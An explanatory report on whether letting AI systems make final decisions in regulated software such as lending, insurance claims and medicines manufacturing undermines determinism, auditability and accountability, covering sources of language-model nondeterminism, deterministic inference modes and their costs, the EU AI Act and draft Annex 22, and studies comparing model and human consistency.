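# Does letting AI make final decisions in regulated software undermine determinism, auditability and legal accountability?

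## What does it mean to give an AI the final decision in regulated software?

Regulated software is software that an organisation may run only on terms set by a law or a public supervisor, because a fault can harm people's health or deprive them of money or a benefit they live on. Banks use it to grant loans, hospitals to deliver treatment, drug makers to release batches and public bodies to pay allowances. Most of it used to consist of fixed rules that programmers wrote. Erica Stanford of the law firm CMS explains in Kerrigan's *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2025) that when such rule-based software fails, someone can generally trace the defect to a responsible human. Organisations now add artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, in the form of models whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules.

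The effect of using AI in regulated software depends on whether the AI makes the final decision. A decision is final if it takes effect for a person or a system without anyone else having to agree. For example, a model makes the final decision when its loan refusals go straight to applicants, but not when it sorts applications for a clerk.

Regulators' demands vary with the software. To assess a loan applicant, a bank uses a statistical model that estimates the risk of default from income, debts and payment history. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice as validating such a model, generally before its first use, comparing its estimates with what borrowers later did, and naming the individuals responsible at each stage. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

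Software can be a medical device, such as the program that reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose of an insulin pump. In the European Union and the United States, the manufacturer must be able to show that the device is safe and works as intended, and must follow up on faults once patients use it. For riskier devices, a regulator or an independent body examines the evidence before the device goes on sale.

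A drug factory may use a camera system to inspect glass vials and reject the cracked ones. The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, would require the factory to describe the model's task in detail, test the model on data kept apart from its training data, and document every later change. The draft would also bar language models from uses that directly affect patients or product quality. The EMA, the EU's medicines agency, was still reviewing that restriction in mid-2026.

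### From a score to an action

The bank's model takes a fixed set of fields and returns one number. A language model takes text, which software has split into tokens (pieces about the length of a short word), and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. There is no written rule behind the answer that an inspector could look up. An AI agent connects a language model to other software. Some of the model's output then consists of commands, such as a database query or a payment order. The surrounding program executes each command and adds the result to the text, from which the model produces the next step. So while a scoring model can return a wrong number, an agent can open the wrong file or pay the wrong person. Sandeep Khuperkar, who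 runs a company that builds AI for financial firms, argues in *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments* (August 2026) that agents need stricter guardrails because they may already have affected a customer or changed a ledger by the time anyone notices an error.

Stanford lists adaptation to new data among the features of autonomous AI. Many systems instead run on a static model, whose parameters the developer has frozen. A static model can still act without anyone's approval, so whether a system makes the final decision is a separate question from whether it keeps learning.

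An insurer might use an AI agent to handle 1,000 claims a day. Each claim arrives as a form, some photographs and perhaps a repair bill. The agent reads them, checks the policy, and pays the claim, refuses it or refers it to a human claims handler. The insurer could give the agent more or less authority, and four arrangements cover most of the range.

At the lowest level of authority, the agent only advises. It writes a note on the file, and the handler reads the file and makes her own decision. At the next level, the agent prepares the complete payment or refusal, and a named handler must approve it before anything happens. Khuperkar recommends this arrangement and takes it from Indian banking, where the person who initiates a transaction never approves it. In his design, the AI has no direct write access to the core systems.

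The third arrangement is bounded delegation. The insurer might let the agent pay household claims of up to €2,000 by itself but require it to refer larger claims, injuries and suspected fraud. This is attractive mainly because it takes less labour than the second arrangement. If a handler needs three minutes to check a proposal, checking a day's 1,000 proposals takes 50 hours. In the fourth arrangement, the agent settles all 1,000 claims alone.

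The line between advising and deciding is less clear than this ladder suggests. Suppose the bank's model only produces a score, and ten lines of ordinary code refuse everyone who scores below 600. The model then counts as advisory, because its output has no effect until a person or ordinary code acts on it. But no human reviews the case, so the score determines who is refused.

### Six terms that come apart

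Much of the disagreement about these arrangements comes from treating several properties as one. Determinism means that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do with new inputs. The factory's camera can be deterministic without being predictable. A frozen model may return the same verdict every time it is given the same image file, but nobody can be sure what it will do with the slightly yellower images that an ageing lamp produces. PIC/S mentions a change in lighting as something that routine monitoring should catch. Conversely, an agent that words every letter to claimants differently but always pays the sum in the policy schedule is not deterministic, but the insurer can predict the payment, which is what matters to the claimant.

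An audit trail is a protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct what was decided, on what input, by which version of the system and under whose authority. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for a decision, and good records do not create that duty. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and sent the US stock market down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Exchanges had kept records of the orders, but regulators could not fully untangle who was responsible, according to Stanford's account, because no single firm appeared to be at fault. It took until 2015 for US prosecutors to charge a trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the crash.

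Liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had detected her but had not classified her as a hazard requiring emergency braking, and the safety driver was streaming a video. Stanford notes that prosecutors charged the driver, not the company. Uber was accountable in the wider sense because it had to answer to investigators for the design of its car and its supervision of drivers, but the criminal liability fell on the driver.

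Rollback means returning a system, its data or an affected person to the state before a decision. A system can have a perfect audit trail and no rollback. The insulin pump's log may record every sensor reading and every dose to the second, but a delivered dose can't be taken back out of the patient. The insurer can restore yesterday's version of the agent and reverse a ledger entry in minutes, but that does little for a claimant who borrowed at high interest to repair a roof after a wrongful refusal.

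### Three positions

Some people think AI should only advise. In practice, this covers the first two arrangements, since in both a person must agree before anything takes effect. John Kearney of MyComplianceOffice, a compliance software vendor, takes this view in FinTech Global's *What decisions can machines be allowed to make?*, a set of interviews with people in the compliance industry. He expects fixed rules with predictable results to remain the core of compliance work, with AI adding to them and humans making the decision. Stephen Lovell of Vixio would likewise automate the preparation and leave the judgement to people.

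Peter Bassill, who sells AI security systems, provides this camp's most technical premise, although he does not himself rule out every delegated action. In a 2025 piece on AI in cyber security, he argued that regulators want to re-run an old decision, trace the model version behind it and identify the human with authority over it, and that none of this is fully achievable unless the model is deterministic. He concedes that the British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he had in mind, did not require determinism as drafted. Re-running a decision also goes beyond an audit trail as defined above, because a record of what the agent did stays true even if a second run gives a different result. It remains an open question whether an inspector needs the record or the re-run.

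Defenders of bounded delegation think that limits can replace a human signature in routine cases. Tim Khamzin of Vivox AI would let machines complete tasks that a policy defines closely, provided that someone monitors the outputs and can trace and reverse them. He would not give machines final authority over account freezes, customer exits or exceptions to policy. Supradeep Appikonda of 4CRisk.ai sees little value in human discretion where a plain rule gives a yes or a no and the remedy is predictable. Alex Mercer of Zeidler Group goes furthest, saying that any compliance decision could be safe to automate if the firm is willing to accept the consequences of getting it wrong. Applied to the insurer, his test leaves out the claimant, whom a wrongful refusal harms before it harms the insurer.

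The third position is that delegating decisions to AI can improve on human decisions, which were never as consistent or as open to inspection as the objection assumes. Appikonda claims better consistency and auditability for rule-like decisions, and Areg Nzsdejan of Cardamon claims more consistent analysis and better outcomes for customers. Both sell the products in question, and neither offers figures. It is still sound to ask how AI compares with the human decisions it replaces, and regulators have begun to ask for this comparison. PIC/S would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory would have to find out how well its human inspectors performed.

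Nzsdejan wants AI to make a vast range of decisions, but he asks whether a machine can take responsibility for a decision with even a 0.01% chance of a serious breach, since nobody can fine or prosecute a machine. At 1,000 claims a day, that chance would mean an average of one serious breach every ten days. He thinks the accountable individual should sign such decisions.

### "High-risk" systems under the EU AI Act

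The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest requirements short of a ban on high-risk systems. Draft guidelines from the European Commission explain the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first is for AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, where those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI in an insulin pump would normally qualify this way. The second is for uses listed in Annex III, which, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include evaluating a person's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and deciding on eligibility for essential public benefits. The bank's model is therefore high-risk, though a system that only detects financial fraud would not be. The manufacture of medicines is on neither list, so the factory's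 camera stays under the manufacturing rules.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends much more on its purpose than on who has the last word. AI that performs a narrow procedural task or merely prepares an assessment can be exempt, but *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that the exceptions never apply to a system on the high-risk list that profiles people. A credit model that evaluates individuals therefore remains high-risk even if it only advises.

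The EU's high-risk rules could cover an AI that advises a person but not one that makes the final decision. Lehtmets (2026) reported in *The Commission just told insurers how high-risk AI will be classified* that the Commission opened a consultation on its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The law firm William Fry reads the draft as leaving systems used solely for claims management outside the insurance category. If the final text keeps that exclusion, the high-risk duties would not apply to an insurer's agent that refuses claims with no human involved, but they would apply to a model that suggests a health insurance premium to an underwriter.

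Providers, who make or sell a high-risk system, and deployers, who use it to decide about others, will have duties that include risk management, logging and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency among the dangers these duties are meant to address. It also postpones the duties, because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in the products in Annex I.

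Even then, the duties will not apply to every system at once. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must instead comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could keep using it without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

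## Why can an AI system answer the same input differently, and can this be fixed?

Bassill's case against AI decisions starts with the claim that nobody can fully re-run an old decision unless the model is deterministic. A static language model often gives different outputs for identical inputs, even though its parameters are frozen and it runs a fixed series of calculations. Some of the causes lie in the software and chips that run the model. Engineers can now remove most of these, but this makes the model run more slowly. Other causes lie outside the model, and improving its calculations doesn't remove them.

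### The random draw

The most obvious source of variation is the weighted random draw that picks each token. The model computes a score for each candidate token, and a token with score s is drawn with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose the insurer's agent has read a claim and must write "pay" or "refuse". "Pay" scores 12.50, "refuse" scores 12.48, and every other token scores far lower. At a temperature of 1, the software will pick "refuse" 49.5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 only reduces that to 47.5%. If the gap had been 5 points instead of 0.02, the software would have picked "refuse" in about seven out of 1,000 runs at a temperature of 1. Random selection therefore matters most for borderline claims, though at high volumes it will also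 produce a few odd results in clear ones.

This source of variation is easy to remove. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. The operator can also keep the random draw but fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, accepts a seed with each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced the feature, the same inputs and seed always yield the same token. Both methods work only if the software computes the same scores every time.

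### Rounding

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format stores it as 1,250.

A computer rounds after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition lacks this property, which is called associativity. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because a format with about 16 significant digits cannot keep the 0.1 when it is added to 1e20, a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Computing 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000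 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Language models often run in a much coarser format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 12.5, it can only represent values 0.0625 apart, such as 12.4375, 12.50 and 12.5625. The computer therefore stores 12.48 as 12.50, and "pay" and "refuse" are tied. The software breaks the tie with a rule, such as taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. But each score is a sum of many products. If adding them in a different order raises the total for "refuse" by one step, to 12.5625, the claimant gets a refusal at temperature 0, although nothing about the claim has changed.

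In the 32-bit format FP32, neighbouring values near 12.5 are about a millionth apart, so the two scores would stay distinct. Only a rounding error far larger than usual could reverse them.

### Other people's requests

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition would change between two runs of the same claim. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split their work among many cores. A common but disputed explanation is that a GPU combines the cores' results in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this explanation, which Thinking Machines quotes and disagrees with. When Thinking Machines' engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got the same bits each time. They point out that a language model's forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far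 into scores for the next token, normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

Thinking Machines instead attributes the variation to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, as a batch, to keep the GPU busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, the GPU splits the sum between two cores so that fewer sit idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to keep the cores busy, so a single core adds a, b, c and d in sequence. Both methods are valid, but rounding can make their results differ.

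The forward pass is therefore deterministic in that the same set of requests always produces exactly the same outputs. An individual user still gets varying results because the batch size depends on the server's load, which the user can't control. If the two decisions are nearly tied, the insurer's agent could pay a claim at midnight and refuse the same claim at nine in the morning because other customers' requests have increased the load.

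The disagreement about the cause matters because the cause affects whether an operator can fix the variation. If it comes from the batch size, the operator can remove it by making the calculation independent of the batch. A race between cores would leave the operator little hope of reproducing a given run.

Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to a version of Qwen3-235B, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the relevant kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever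 the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation in that set-up, but weaker evidence about decisions. Both birthplaces are correct, and an insurer can't use a test with one open-ended prompt to estimate how often "pay" would turn into "refuse".

### Different chips

Yuan and colleagues also varied the equipment. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The results varied most for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attempted the 30 problems in the AIME'24 mathematics test. In bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answer to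 the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero.

The accuracy figure looks large because the test has only 30 problems. Each correct answer adds 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger test, it was about 1 point. But the model's text can vary a lot even when its accuracy is stable. In bfloat16, the text differed between set-ups at some point for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. A bank that monitored only its agent's overall accuracy could miss this variation, because the average would not change if two applicants' outcomes swapped.

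Long answers are more likely to differ between runs because each new token is another opportunity for a near-tie, and the model then builds on whichever token the software picked. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that point.

Calculating in FP32 would remove nearly all of this variation, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. They propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With LayerCast, outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

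LayerCast makes rounding errors small but not identical on every chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran its matrix multiplications on three Nvidia GPU designs, and none of seven test cases gave identical bits on all three. Nvidia's software selects different kernels for different chips. Automatic tuning, which tries several kernel configurations and keeps the fastest, can also change the results. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the same tuning search on the same GPU, it selected a different configuration in one of nine cases. Their method, ReproFuse, fixes the configuration in advance and produced identical bits on all three chips. It covers the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but not every other part of the model.

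### What deterministic modes cost

SGLang and vLLM, another open-source program for serving models, now provide much of this through a deterministic mode based on batch-invariant kernels, which the operator turns on with a single setting. In LMSYS's tests of 50 trials each, SGLang produced up to 18 distinct outputs in its ordinary mode and only one per test in its deterministic mode. At launch, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but SGLang's documentation now includes an example of one. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labelled its mode a beta feature in late 2026.

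Estimates of how much determinism slows a model down vary widely. Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in vLLM's default mode and 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Both used a model with 8 billion parameters. On a model almost 30 times as large, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels raised the time to generate one token for each of 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. In their worst case, the server's throughput fell by 74%, so an operator would need nearly four times as many machines for the same work. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring determinism can slow down every other request in its batch, and that throughput fell by 56% in one such case.

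Faster methods exist. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt by itself and then pads the batch with dummy entries so that it is always the same size. The fast standard kernels then add numbers in the same order every time. This cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6.

Even that is expensive for a company that provides a model to millions of people, but it matters less to the insurer. If the insurer's agent writes 5,000 tokens per claim and works through the day's 1,000 claims in batches of 32, generating the text would take about 50 minutes at the standard speed and a little under four hours with batch-invariant kernels, based on Zhao and colleagues' timings. These figures exclude the time needed to read the documents. An insurer could run the slower mode overnight, but a bank that must approve card payments within a second might not be able to use it.

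Turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee determinism. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes by comparing the model's raw scores bit for bit. They varied the batch size, the way the server split up a long prompt, and its reuse of stored intermediate results. They also checked whether the scores stayed the same when the server read a piece of text as part of the prompt instead of generating it. On Llama3.1-8B, both vLLM configurations and one SGLang configuration passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category, and vLLM's scores didn't match in any of the 90 comparisons where the prompt was split differently.

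Qin and colleagues built a competing system, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, so they have some interest in showing that other systems fail. They also acknowledge that a mismatch in the scores is not necessarily a bug, and it may not change the answer. Still, their result is consistent with vLLM's documentation, which lists Llama 3.1 and a Gemma 2 model as validated, but not Gemma 3. A firm that depends on a deterministic mode should test it on its own model.

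Firms that rent access to a model have less control over whether its answers repeat. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a seed setting that makes a "best effort" at determinism but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI now marks the setting as deprecated, which normally means customers should stop relying on it. It recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a customer who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum could find no way to set a seed in Responses. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure service, gives the same warning about seeds and says that allowing longer outputs generally makes responses less deterministic. Anthropic's customers can't always ask for greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

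A bank that wants identical outputs in 2026 will probably have to run a downloadable model on machines it controls, or find a provider willing to promise determinism in a contract.

### Output drift in financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM measured how consistently five models performed three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing short client messages in a fixed format, and translating questions into database queries. They ran each model 16 times per condition and counted outputs as identical only if the text matched exactly. At temperature 0, the shares of identical outputs were as follows.

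| Model | Questions on filings | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the two smallest models also began to vary in their answers to the questions about filings, with 56.3% and 87.5% of outputs identical. The database queries stayed identical for every model except GPT-OSS-120B. A query has to follow a strict syntax, so there are fewer ways to word it.

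Khatchadourian and Franco go beyond their evidence when they conclude that inconsistency is a property of large models and that financial firms should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical answers from a model nearly twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B after changing only the kernels, and vLLM lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models on which it has validated its deterministic mode. The low scores in the table may be due more to how the provider ran the model than to the model itself. IBM makes Granite, one of the two models with a perfect record.

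The perfect record is also uncertain. With 16 identical outputs out of 16, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 80.6%. None of the three tasks was a decision about a customer, and the measure counts different wording as drift even if the facts are the same, so a bank can't use the table to estimate how many loan decisions would change. The table does show that consistency at temperature 0 depends heavily on the model, the task and the set-up, and that a firm can measure it for its own case with a few hundred runs.

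### New versions and changing surroundings

A deterministic mode only controls the calculation. Under Qin and colleagues' formal definition, two requests with the same prompt and the same sampler state (the seed and anything else that affects the draw) must produce bit-for-bit identical scores and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach. This applies only within a fixed configuration, meaning the same parameters, number formats and relevant hardware and software. Zhao and colleagues likewise exclude changes of chip, kernel version and number format from CoRun's guarantee. Qin and colleagues' definition also doesn't require the output to be correct, so a system that wrongly refused the same claim every time would satisfy it.

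OpenAI tells customers in *Advanced usage* that changes on its side can affect determinism. In OpenAI (2023), the company said it might update its servers' numerical configuration a few times a year. It gave customers a code, the system fingerprint, that would reveal these updates, but has since deprecated that too. A bank that runs its own model can choose not to update anything, but to re-run a loan decision after five years, it would need the original parameters and software and a working GPU of the original type.

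Freezing the configuration also preserves its faults. Khatchadourian and Franco mention a September 2025 report in which Anthropic traced random anomalies in Claude's output to a wrongly compiled sampling algorithm that affected only certain batch sizes. An operator would want to repair such a fault immediately, even though doing so would change some outputs.

AI agents add a source of variation that no kernel can remove, because an agent's input includes whatever it looks up while working. Suppose the insurer re-runs a March claim in June. The agent might find a newer price list for roof repairs, or a weather service might fail to respond and leave it without evidence of the storm. If the agent keeps notes on past cases, it may find that the insurer has already paid this claim and refuse it as a duplicate.

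Searching a collection of documents can lead to different answers even when the documents haven't changed. Khatchadourian and Franco report that temperature 0 was not enough to prevent differences in their earlier runs, partly because the search software returned passages in varying order. They solved this with a fixed rule that ranks passages by relevance and breaks ties by their position in the filing.

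The date can have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date. When their test runs spanned two days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs, but none would have if the date had been fixed. They warn that this effect can look like a hardware problem.

Ordinary software also gives a new answer when data it uses, such as a price list, changes. But an agent chooses each step based on what it has read so far, so a small change early on can lead it to different files and tools. If each step had a 99% chance of going the same way as before, a 20-step task would follow the same path about 82% of the time.

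This doesn't violate determinism in the strict sense, because the agent received different inputs even though the claimant submitted the same claim. To make the second run match the first, the insurer would have to save every tool result, note and timestamp from March and feed them back to the same version of the agent. An audit trail requires much of the same record-keeping.

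## Do regulated decisions need identical outputs, or only predictable ones?

Making an AI system repeat its outputs exactly takes extra computing power and limits which models a firm can use. The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that test results then carry over to real use. If a deterministic system handles a test claim correctly once, it will handle that same claim correctly every time. An insurer learns less from a pass if the system's outputs vary. If the system wrongly refused a particular claim in one run out of 100, it would pass a single test of that claim 99% of the time, and the insurer would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

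Identical outputs also matter for equal treatment. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, cite James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. The facts of a case cannot explain why a parent lost a coin toss. Random decisions also favor people who apply repeatedly. If a bank's system has a 10% chance of approving an applicant it should refuse, she can raise her chance of approval to 41% by applying five times.

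Engineers rely on determinism when they repair faults. They re-run the case that went wrong, change one part of the system and see whether the error disappears. If the same input can produce different outputs, they can't tell from one good run whether they fixed the fault or got lucky.

### The draft Annex 22

The clearest legal statement of this view is the draft Annex 22, which would add a chapter on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on it from July to October 2025. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only static models with deterministic output. Models that keep learning, or that might give different outputs for identical inputs, "should not be used" there. The draft also excludes generative AI and language models from these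 applications. A factory could still use a language model for less critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that its outputs were suitable.

The rest of the draft relies on tests the factory runs before using the model. A process expert sets the pass marks before testing, and they must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The factory then places the model, the software around it and the whole process under change control. It must document any change to these, or even to the type of vial the camera photographs, and evaluate whether to retest the model. It must fully justify any decision not to retest.

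The draft presents the exclusion of language models as a consequence of the determinism rule. But an operator can now run some frozen language models in a way that gives identical outputs, and the draft would still exclude them by name. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives better reasons for caution. A factory can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data of a model that another company trained on much of the web. A model's explanation of its answer is only more output and may not describe the calculation behind the answer. A high token probability doesn't mean that the resulting statement is true. The provider of a rented model may also change it without the factory noticing. Running a downloaded model would avoid this last problem, but a deterministic mode doesn't help with the other three.

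The EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). In one of them, *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked for a clear statement that quality risk management, the industry's method of matching controls to risks, applies to AI. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group would decide whether the text could focus on how a model affects patients and product quality, and how the factory can reduce the risks, instead of whether the model is deterministic.

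The agency held a workshop on this from 30 June to 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. In the announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models and what evidence would justify relying on guardrails. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

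The exclusion was still only a proposal in mid-November 2026, because no final text of Annex 22 had appeared. On 4 November, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. PIC/S announced several new documents that autumn, but Annex 22 was not among them. In February the EMA had expected to publish the annex by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 instead.

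In an April 2026 warning letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead told a drug manufacturer that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). This requirement applies whether or not the agent would give the same output again.

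### New cases, reworded cases and repeated errors

Determinism guarantees the same output only when the input is exactly the same, and in practice inputs rarely repeat exactly. Even if a worker sends the same vial past the factory's camera twice, the glass will have turned slightly and some pixels will differ. A deterministic model could therefore reject a vial that it accepted a minute earlier.

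Text has the same problem. One claimant writes that the storm took some tiles off the roof, and another that some tiles came off in the storm. The model receives different tokens and computes different scores, even if the operator controls the rounding carefully. This may change the decision, and researchers don't always check whether it does. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a paper on using language models to interpret legal language, mentions a study by Luo and colleagues in which a system explained legal terms about as well as human experts. The study did not test whether the results held across different prompts.

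Determinism isn't enough to treat like cases alike, because two households with similar roofs and similar damage never file identical claims. The insurer needs a model whose decision doesn't depend on irrelevant details, and can test for this by changing the wording of a claim, the claimant's name or the order of the photographs. It can easily solve the narrower problem of people resubmitting the same claim by storing the first decision and returning it again.

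A deterministic system can also repeat the same error in every similar case. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, meaning departures from procedure in a medicines factory. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But when the team compared several months of ratings by site, they found one site where the tool had never rated a deviation high-risk. That site did packaging, while the tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the deviation low or medium, and some of those deviations should have been rated high.

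Bhandari doesn't say whether the tool was deterministic, but a deterministic version would have underrated the same incidents. Fixed rules can repeat an error on a much larger scale, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one unlawful averaging method to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. But when errors are consistent, once someone finds the pattern, the organisation can search its records for every case that fits.

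Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how often models contradict themselves on difficult questions. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had a language model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then asked three models which party should win each case, repeating the question 20 times per model at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

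An insurer would probably see less instability on routine claims, because experienced judges had disagreed about every one of these cases and the models date from 2024. A disproportionate number of the questions on which GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable also got the same answer in nearly every run.

GPT-4o agreed with the court's majority 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%. A deterministic mode would have eliminated the instability, but there is no reason to think it would have made the models much better than a coin toss at matching the court. A legal expert compared pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weight given to the competing arguments. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article about language models in legal practice, argues that identical questions should get identical answers, but it accepts that more than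 one answer may be viable when the law allows several approaches. On such a question, a deterministic model always gives the same answer, and the user can't see that the alternative was almost as likely.

An operator can use this variation to choose cases for human review. Suppose the insurer runs every claim five times, with random draws, and refers it to a handler unless all five answers agree. A claim the agent would refuse in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of reaching a handler. For a claim it would refuse in only 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%. This method finds near-ties, but it misses errors the agent makes every time. It may also miss cases people would find difficult, because instability varies greatly between models. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as would be expected if their instability were independent.

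### How much do human decisions vary?

Some defenders of delegation reply that human decisions vary too. The best-known evidence is a study at an insurance company, described in *Noise* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Underwriters independently set premiums for the same realistic but invented customers. Two underwriters' premiums typically differed by 55% of their average, as when one asks for $9,500 and the other $16,700. The company's executives had expected about 10%. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, the typical difference was 43%.

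These percentages are not directly comparable with the ones for language models, because the insurance study compared different people, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured instability by comparing each model with itself. A closer equivalent is the agreement between different models, which chose the same party 70% to 79% of the time. The tasks also differ, since a premium can take any value, while the models only chose between two parties.

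Even when people and models do the same task, the choice of cases can determine which look more consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme picked cases in which three judges had split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs of judges disagreed on each question. This gave the judges a disagreement rate of 67%, far above that of the models. A fair comparison would give the same ordinary claims to several handlers and to the agent, and have the results checked by someone who doesn't know which decisions were the agent's.

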